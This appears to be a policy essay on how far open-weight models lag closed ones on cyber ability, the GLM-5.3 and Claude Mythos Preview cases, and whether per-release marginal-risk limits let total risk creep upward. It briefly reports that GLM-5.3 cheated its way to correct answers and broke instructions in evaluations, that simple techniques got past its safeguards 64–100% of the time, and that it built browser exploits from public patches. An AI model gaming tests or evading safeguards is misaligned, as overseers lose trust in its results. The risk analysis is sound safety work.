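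In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. It gave models 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and some for a security expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI trusts this result less because it has few such simulations, and they lack active defenders. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which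 supports the shorter estimate.

For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research on the subject, gives shorter lags.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | almost 7 months |
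| Lee and Barry | Index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best as of October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best of January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |

The table doesn't show a clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed since 2025, but Lee and Barry's later figure, from a different test, is at the upper end of AISI's range. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag.

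All these figures describe past gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which crossed one threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Open models could take more or less time to match today's closed models. AISI likewise warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

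Price also matters. AISI estimated that one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A cheaper open-weight model can let more people attempt an attack, or let the same people attempt it more often, even if it is no more capable than an older closed one.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but didn't release it to the public. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most concerned that the model could not only find complex flaws in software but also turn them into exploits, or working methods of attack, and link these into a complete attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also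 reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly, so people could soon get at least some of the capabilities Anthropic was withholding, though only with OpenAI's safeguards in place.

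Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but it can't keep them running when others run the model on their own computers.

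On September 29, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models like Mythos Preview were now available without meaningful safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this contrast. The finding mainly shows that attackers wouldn't need to retrain GLM-5.3 to get past its refusals. This matters less than it would for a closed model, because anyone can train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

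Whether GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview depends on the task. *Section 3*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives Mythos Preview's score on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in open-source software. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on two tests of building exploits.

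| Test | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 83% | no comparison | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | no comparison | 78.0% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | no comparison | 247 | 130 |

Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview's cyber scores, according to Epoch AI. Mythos Preview was therefore probably also well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building exploits, the ability that had concerned Anthropic most. The lag of six to seven months that Lee and Barry found also suggests this, because counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 had fully matched Mythos Preview, the lag would have been less than five months.

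Benchmark scores can mislead. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations.

A more practical test used the Firefox browser. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call the time between publication and update the patch gap. They tested GLM-5.3 on six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only information that was public when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours per version to find a way to break into the browser.

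GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six, for about $1,000 each, and once took only 12 hours. In each case it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. On the most recent versions, a flaw from the patch gap wasn't enough to get past Firefox's protections, so GLM-5.3 combined it with a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers called the work a security exercise, and the model never refused. But the Firefox work cost over $100,000 in total, including preparation, and similar attacks on Google Chrome failed after the researchers had spent around $100,000.

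Mythos Preview had done something similar in June, when it built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. GLM-5.3's higher success rate, six out of six, isn't comparable because Anthropic counted individual patches, whereas GLM-5.3 needed to find only one way into each version. GLM-5.3's exploits read files, while those in Anthropic's study let an attacker run code.

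GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at reproducing known flaws and probably worse at exploiting them, but it could still break into a browser with 200 million users.

### Whether an open Mythos would have been "more or less fine"

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, used GLM-5.3 to test the warnings about Mythos Preview. A few weeks before the end of October, he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability as Mythos Preview, yet there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. He inferred that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration rather than a step change in risk.

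A wave of critical flaw disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert (2026) revisited his argument on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it, but said he was nervous and not a cybersecurity expert. He thought "fine" undersold the problem for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period, and he now predicted an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also stressed that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone who wants to use the Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the page.

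Lambert quotes the warnings he was arguing against. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic warned that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that attackers would get exploits for nearly all software before its makers knew about the flaws, causing chaos. Lambert finds this prediction more reasonable, but writes that so far the chaos has affected only those who run large digital products.

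The number of recorded flaws rose sharply in 2026. Lambert describes the rise as exponential and expects it to take a long time to level off. But attackers exploit only some recorded flaws. If the number of recorded flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. That would be a real increase in danger and would fit Lambert's description of an acceleration. If defenders fix most of the additional flaws first, attackers may exploit only a few more than before.

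Nobody can attribute the rise in recorded flaws to GLM-5.3 alone. Defenders with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 of the year's flaws in critical software, though these may not all appear in the public count. Z.ai lists 2,436 flaws that it identified in 269 open-source projects. Defenders therefore found many of the recorded flaws first, and a higher count partly reflects better defence. The count also doesn't measure how much damage each exploited flaw caused.

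What happened after August is also weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 was probably weaker at building exploits, and it arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the stronger model before defenders had fixed those flaws. The evidence so far favours Lambert's account of what GLM-5.3 did, but it doesn't establish his claim about an open Mythos.

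### The cost of a head start

Even if an equivalent model is certain to come, releasing one now brings the harm forward. Suppose a release adds a 0.5% chance of a serious attack in each month before anything equivalent is available. If a rival will publish an equivalent in four months, the added chance of at least one such attack is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴ ≈ 2%

In this simple model, the risk after four months is the same whether or not the developer releases. A developer who argues that somebody will soon release the same thing overlooks the added risk during the first four months. With a lag of six to seven months, the added risk at the same invented rate would be about 3%. Z.ai's two-week delay would have avoided about a quarter of a percentage point of risk.

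The developer doesn't know when the rival will publish. If the equivalent is equally likely to take four months or twelve, the expected added risk is nearly 4%, the average of about 2% for four months and almost 6% for twelve. A developer who assumes the earlier date would underestimate the expected risk by half.

The monthly risk probably isn't constant. It may be highest in the first weeks, when attackers can use flaws that nobody has fixed. A release can also make later releases happen sooner if competitors learn from it or train on its output, as Thinking Machines did with earlier open models when it made Inkling. In that case, the risk after the fourth month still depends on the original release decision.

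Releasing a model earlier also brings its benefits sooner. Four more months of access may be worth a 2% risk of an attack that would disrupt a few businesses, but it is hardly worth the same risk of an attack that would shut down hospitals across a country.

### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. They can search their own software for flaws before attackers have a comparable tool, as Glasswing's participants did. But finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it. In open-source software, publishing the fix also shows attackers where to look, so fixing many flaws creates many new patch gaps.

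Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to deploy, and moving them more quickly from test versions to the versions most people use. They also advise against patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build its exploits. Keeping source code private protects software only partly. Anthropic showed that Mythos Preview could work backwards from 21 Windows patches without the source code, and the model built eight complete attacks that gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine.

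Defenders need capable models for this work, but widening access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, with options such as monitored access through an interface, fine-tuning on the developer's own computers, and checks on who counts as a defender. Access has to widen quickly, because what defenders learn from a model becomes less useful as attackers get better models.

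Several models can be released in the short time that defenders have to prepare. CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which had led the open-weight models in June. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may be stronger still at this kind of work, were due in early November. A hospital that takes six months to update its computers could see the baseline move several times before it finishes.

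### When the baseline falls

The set of models that people can download only grows, but the harm those models can do may shrink. Ament and colleagues told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had used, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27. GLM-5.3 then became less useful against anyone who installed the update, so in the formula, R(B) fell while B stayed the same.

When better defences lower the baseline, the marginal risk of the next release can fall or rise. Suppose they cut attackers' success with the best open-weight model from 8% to 4%. If they also cut success with the candidate model from 9% to 4.5%, its marginal risk falls from one percentage point to half a point. If the candidate is good enough to get around the new defences and stays at 9%, its marginal risk rises to five points. A developer that delayed a release while defenders worked would have to repeat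 its tests to find out which had happened.

This possibility gives a developer a reason to wait even when it is unsure whether a release is dangerous, because it can't take back the weights once it publishes them. If waiting turns out to be a mistake, the developer can still publish the weights later, and people lose some months of use.

A developer can withdraw a closed model after release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a US government directive that required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so in June it disabled both models worldwide. No developer could have carried out a similar order for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model.

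Published weights can also become more dangerous after release. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to improve a downloaded model in the same way. A test of GLM-5.2 in June would have missed much of the capability that further training could add to its base model by August.

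### Copies of a developer's own work

A developer may have helped create the rival model that it now wants to put in its baseline. This can happen through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, didn't respond to Axios' request for comment, and the suggestion remains unproven.

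There is also disagreement about how much such copying moves the baseline. A White House memorandum of April 2026 stated that models made through unauthorised distillation don't replicate the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity abilities of the earlier GLM 5.1 as an example.

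Suppose Graphistry is right and Anthropic or OpenAI is deciding whether to release another model. To judge only what the new release would change, the company should include GLM-5.2 and anything Z.ai built on it in the baseline. Attackers can download those models regardless of their origin, and could still do so if the company withheld the new one.

A company should count the likely copies of a model when it decides whether to release it. R(B with m) is the expected harm in the world with m, which includes the models that others build from m. Suppose attackers succeed 8% of the time before a company releases a closed model. The model's safeguards work, so it adds nothing directly, but it enables a rival to publish an open-weight model that raises the success rate to 12%. The company then releases a second model, which raises the rate to 13%. If the company ignores copies in the first decision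 and includes them in the baseline for the second, it reports a total increase of one percentage point when the actual increase is five. To get the right total, it must attribute to the first release the four points that came from the copy, minus any that would have come from elsewhere.

That share is hard to estimate. The rival might have reached 12% without help a few months later, in which case the first release only made the harm happen sooner. A company can also help competitors who don't distill its model, by publishing a technique or just by showing that something is possible.

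A company should count copies of its models toward its own effect on the baseline, even if the size of that effect is uncertain. Otherwise, a company that fails to stop others from copying its models would get a more dangerous baseline, which would make its next release easier to justify. Anthropic's policy limits marginal risk analysis to risks "unavoidably posed" by other systems, and a risk that a company could have prevented by guarding its own model better doesn't obviously qualify. If a company does include a copy in the baseline, it should at least publish its estimate of how much its own work contributed to the copy, and use that estimate when deciding how widely to offer its next model.

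## Whether small permitted increases add up

A developer that counts every released model in its baseline measures only the risk its new model adds. A rule that allows any increase below a certain size puts no limit on the total, because developers can keep releasing models that each add a small increase.

Let R₀ be the expected harm before the first release and Rₖ the expected harm after release number k. The marginal risk of that release is Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁, and the marginal risks of n releases add up to

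(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

When each release's marginal risk is measured against the level of risk just before it, the marginal risks of successive releases add up to the whole rise in total risk, because the intermediate levels cancel. If no release may add more than c, n releases can still raise total risk by as much as n × c, a limit that grows with every release.

In the worked example, attackers succeed 2% of the time with web search and 9% of the time with the candidate model. Suppose that the success rate rose to 9% over six releases, starting with the models of 2023, and that developers may release any model that raises the rate by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

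| Release | Success rate afterwards | Rise since the previous release | Rise since web search | Rise since the models of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 point | 1 point | – |
| 2 | 4.2% | 1.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 5.5% | 1.3 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 6.8% | 1.3 points | 4.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 8% | 1.2 points | 6 points | 5 points |
| 6 | 9% | 1 point | 7 points | 6 points |

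All six models pass when each is compared with the previous release, yet the total rise is 7 points, more than four times the limit. Under the same limit, every model from the second onwards fails if the baseline is fixed at web search, and every model from the third onwards fails if it is fixed at 2023. If every developer had followed the rule with the 2023 baseline, nobody would have released a model that took attackers above 4.5%.

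If the limit were a ratio, each permitted increase would be larger than the last, and six increases of 50% each would take attackers from 2% to nearly 23%.

Small steps are also hard to detect. By the sample-size formula used earlier for uplift trials, a trial would need at least 3,800 people in each group to detect any one of the six steps reliably, but only about 160 to detect the whole rise from 2% to 9%. If each developer ran a trial with 160 people per group, probably none of the six would find a significant difference, and all could truthfully report no significant uplift over the models already available.

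The steps add up to the actual rise in attackers' success rate only if nothing else changes. If better defences lower that rate by 2 percentage points over the same period, the six steps still sum to 7 points, but attackers end at 7% instead of 9%.

### Smaller steps and more developers

The AI researcher David Scott Krueger makes the comparison with a careless virus laboratory in his post *Marginal risk is BS*. He also gives two reasons why a limit on each release is weak.

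A developer can stay within a limit on marginal risk by splitting a large increase across several releases. Suppose each release may raise attackers' success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, and a developer has a model that would raise it from 9% to 12%. If the developer first releases a weaker version that raises the rate to 10.5%, and the full version a month later, both releases pass. This works only if the developer may count its own earlier models in the baseline.

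Smaller steps can also make releases safer. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, so it could look for misuse of one version before publishing the next. But this helps only if the developer is prepared to stop when it finds misuse, and a limit on the risk added by each step gives the developer no reason to stop because of harm from earlier steps.

The other reason is that several developers add risk at the same time. Krueger calculates that if ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total goes up by 10%. Krueger concedes in a footnote that simple multiplication can overstate the total, because the risks from different developers overlap.

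Whether small permitted increases add up depends on the baseline each company uses. Suppose ten companies each release a model that raises risk by one point over its baseline. If they release one after another, and each baseline includes the earlier models, the total increase is ten points by definition. If they all use the same baseline and release on the same day, the models may give attackers much the same help, and the total increase may be little more than one point. Real releases probably fall somewhere in between, since companies often test their models at the same time.

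### Gradual erosion, sudden collapse and "risk creep"

In the six-release example, nobody breaks a rule. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of gradual erosion to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. Several companies each lower their safeguards a little, each reasonably judges its own contribution to be small, and the total risk rises without anyone noticing.

They distinguish this from a race to the bottom, which needs only one careless developer. Suppose the best model available takes attackers to 3%, and several companies have stronger models behind safeguards. A developer that ignores the limit then publishes a model that takes attackers to 9%. Any other model of that strength immediately appears to add no risk, with or without safeguards, and the companies that paid for safeguards are at a disadvantage if they keep them.

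The two problems need different responses. A stricter limit on each step would slow gradual erosion, but it would not restrain a developer that ignores limits. A fixed baseline can't undo the careless release, but it stops the other companies from using that release as an excuse. Williams and colleagues think both problems are plausible. They expect a public backlash to come later if the risk rises gradually, although researchers or journalists might notice the trend, especially after a visible incident.

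Erosion can also begin with a company that isn't careless. Meta's 2025 framework let it consider benefits as well as risks when it released models below its critical threshold. Williams and colleagues point out that this might lead Meta to accept weaker safeguards on a useful model, and that other companies might then lower theirs because Meta's model was available. Those companies would not have shown that their own models brought the same benefits.

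In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave a similar warning about "risk creep", the danger that many models, each adding too little risk to cross a threshold, might together add a lot. The warning carries some weight because the Forum's members make the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about open-weight releases, as do Tse and colleagues. Z.AI helped to write Tse and colleagues' framework while publishing some of the most capable open-weight models.

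The Frontier Model Forum did not endorse a fixed baseline, though. It objected that such a baseline could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals were less strict, that developers might be unable to maintain it without industry-wide or international standards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. It left the question open but described one possible approach, in which developers would commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to compare. This would keep any one company from falling behind the rest, but it would not prevent standards from declining across the industry, because the baseline developers had committed to would decline too.

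### Parfit's torturers and the asbestos mines

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a well-known version of the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to a different victim. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that each torturer still acts just as wrongly.

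Another of Parfit's cases is closer to a moving baseline. A torturer acts alone, and his victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns of the switch would inflict. He turns the switch once. Parfit was inclined to think this was wrong, but knew many people who disagreed. He therefore preferred to explain the guilt of the thousand torturers by what they do together, which doesn't require deciding whether the single torturer acts wrongly.

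Parfit later changed his mind about that explanation. In a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of what a group does. It is enough to judge each act by its own possible effects, good and bad, weighted by likelihood. If that is right, a developer can base its decision on the marginal effects of its own release, but it must count even small harms.

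Small increases in risk from AI releases are easier to recognize as harmful than the imperceptible pain inflicted by Parfit's harmless torturers, because one extra percentage point means one more successful attack in every hundred attempts. Parfit also thought it implausible to claim that a very small chance is not a chance. His example was nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If there are 100 reactors, each with 100 components that have a one in a million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, these engineers would approve every component. But after 100 days the risk would have been run a million times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

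Courts face a related problem with the five asbestos mines, any two of which are enough to cause the worker's cancer. If a court measures what each mine adds to the other four, each adds nothing, so the total is zero even though the worker is dying. If the court instead counts the mines in the order the worker joined them, the second adds all the harm, which makes the total correct but lets the other four owners escape blame.

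The courts that hold every owner liable avoid both results by dropping the "but-for" test, under which a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without their conduct. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar liability when several models contribute to harming one person, for example by producing sexual images without consent. The asbestos rule goes further than the summation argument requires. Each developer in the six-release example added something, so a court could hold all six partly responsible without dropping the but-for test.

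### When the sum may be acceptable

A supporter of marginal risk can accept that small increases in risk add up but deny that this is a problem, because benefits add up too. If each release does more good than harm, then so do all the releases together. On this view, the fault in the six-release example is the fixed tolerance of 1.5 points, which allows a release regardless of its benefits.

Suppose each percentage point of attackers' success rate costs $10 million a year, and the benefits of new models shrink as people's most pressing needs are met.

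| Release | Added harm ($ million a year) | Added benefit ($ million a year) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 | +18 |
| 3 | 13 | 20 | +7 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | −3 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| All six | 70 | 110 | +40 |

The six releases together leave society $40 million a year better off, so the 7-point rise may be acceptable. But the fixed tolerance allowed three releases that did more harm than good. If developers had compared harm with benefit each time, they would have stopped after the third release, and the gain would have been $55 million.

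The defence works as long as developers estimate harms and benefits well and count only what each release adds. This is most realistic for frequent, moderate harms such as fraud, where there are records to learn from. The defence fails if developers count all of their models' benefits instead of only the added ones, because six developers could then each claim most of the same $110 million.

It also fails if developers round the harm down. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, discusses a version of Parfit's case in which each torturer gains something noticeable by pressing the button. Any gain justifies the unnoticeable harm to each victim if that harm counts as zero. But if it counts in full, each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain for each of a thousand people, which together equals what one person suffers in a day of torture, and few gains would justify that.

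Errors add up as well. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many releases, but a shared bias doesn't. If all six developers underestimate the annual harm by $7 million, the true total is $42 million higher than they think, and the apparent gain of $40 million becomes a loss of $2 million.

Conditions can change after a release, too. Suppose attackers learn to target hospitals and the damage from each successful attack doubles. The harm from all six models rises to $140 million a year, more than their benefits. The developer of a closed model can respond by tightening its safeguards, but nobody can withdraw open weights whose release looked worthwhile when the damage was lower.

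Even correct estimates show only that the world is better than it was at the start. As Parfit acknowledged in his draft, two people can each make the best choice given what the other does and still do worse than they could have done together. If the six developers could have agreed to improve their safeguards first, they might have kept most of the benefits with much less harm. The hospitals may also be worse off despite a positive total if other people receive the benefits.

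### What the remedies would need

The easiest remedy is to report each release against both a fixed and a moving baseline. In the example, the sixth developer would report that its model adds 1 point to what attackers can do today and brings the total increase since web search to 7 points. Readers could then see the accumulation, which the first figure alone does not show. This goes further than Chen and Alaga's request that developers say which baseline they use. The reports would need a common starting date and the same test each time to be comparable.

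New trials without AI are getting harder to run, so developers could estimate the fixed baseline from historical records, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does. They could agree on one estimate and keep it for later releases. But reporting doesn't limit risk by itself, because a company can publish the 7 points and release the model anyway.

#### Re-evaluation triggers

Tse and colleagues propose "delta evaluation triggers" in their November 2026 framework for open-weight models. A developer would have to re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, architecture, later training, tool use or form of release, instead of relying only on an earlier assessment. This would cover a model like GLM-5.3, whose new abilities all came from further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2.

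The triggers catch a series of small increases only if a developer measures the change since its last full evaluation. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to companies' safety frameworks, quotes an earlier rule that set a threshold at a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for efficiency). Suppose a developer makes two threefold increases in a row. Neither reaches the threshold if the developer compares each model with the one before it. But the second model is a ninefold increase over the last one the developer fully tested, so that comparison would exceed the threshold.

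The triggers also depend on changes to the developer's own model, so a rival's release would not set them off. To cover this, Tse and colleagues separately ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends in capability call for a different threshold. Such a review would need a fixed date and a rule about what happens next. Tse and colleagues accept that if a review finds a released open-weight model too dangerous, only measures elsewhere, such as better defences, can help.

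Few companies have a good system for acting on what they learn after a release. Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind 10% on how it incorporates newly discovered risks. The company promised to update its list of risk areas at least once a year, but did not explain how discovering a new risk would lead it to reconsider its analysis.

#### A cumulative limit

A cumulative limit would cap the total rise since a fixed date, so developers couldn't get round it by taking smaller steps. With a cap of 4 points above web search, the third release in the example passes because it brings the total to 3.5. The fourth would bring it to 4.8 and so fails, though a weaker model that added half a point could still pass.

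*CENTRY* (2026) describes a similar idea, a "risk budget" that limits the expected harm from each component of a single AI system. Applying a budget to successive releases by different companies is harder, because the companies would need a common unit and a way to divide the budget. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes a step towards a common unit by translating companies' cybersecurity thresholds into additional expected harm per year under different forms of release. Its numbers are illustrative guesses. Better ones would require structured estimates from experts, records of past incidents, tests on simulated networks, and audits of how well safeguards work.

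The budget would also need to be recalculated regularly. *CENTRY* treats risk as changing with a model's data, computing resources and deployment, so a model could use up more of the budget after its release. Better defences could free some of it again.

A company must also be unable to move the cap when it becomes inconvenient. *Silent Revision* compares versions of a policy that originally ruled out releasing a model externally once it reached the high-risk threshold. The later text allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. That change may be sensible, but a cap that a company can rewrite in the same way would become another moving baseline.

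#### A limit on the rate

Krueger mentioned that a developer could be allowed a certain rate of increase in risk, but had not seen anyone propose it. A combined limit of 1.5 points a year for all developers would apply per year rather than per release, so fourteen releases that each added half a point in one year would exceed it. If each company had its own limit of 1.5 points a year, ten companies could still add 15 points a year.

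A rate limit doesn't cap the total, which could rise by 15 points in ten years even under the shared limit. The limit mainly gives defenders time. If they reduce attackers' success by 1.5 points a year, the total stays level, and if they manage only half a point, it rises by one point a year. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to measure defences as well as models.

In 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) suggests that, if pacing becomes necessary, governments should first specify the threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, then use incentives to influence companies that exceed it. The incentives would apply only above that threshold, so small increases in risk below it could still add up.

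*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes a procedure that could help monitor the pace of AI progress. Evaluators would quantify that progress, establish its usual trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. The procedure is designed to detect acceleration in AI research. It would be a poor way to limit accumulated risk, because if risk rose by the same amount every year, each new model would fit the trend.

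#### A body that tracks the total

Both kinds of limit require someone to add up the increases. Williams and colleagues think gradual erosion is especially plausible when no regulator or other body monitors total risk. Anthropic requires board approval when it relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, but this can't replace such monitoring because the board sees only one company's decisions in detail.

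An outside body could measure the total increase more easily than developers can measure the increase from each release. It could give one group the best available models, in combination if that works better, and compare that group with one that has only the tools of the fixed baseline. In the example, 160 people per group would be enough to detect the full 7-point rise, but detecting the 2.2-point rise after the second release would take about 970. The body wouldn't need to know how much each company had added until it had to divide up an allowance.

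The body would need access to closed models before release, information about their safeguards, and reports of actual attacks. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States already do part of this work by comparing models' cyber abilities. To enforce a limit, the body would also need the power to delay a release and a way to reach developers in other countries. Without that power, it could still publish the total each year, so that a developer announcing a one-point increase would have to present it alongside the other six.
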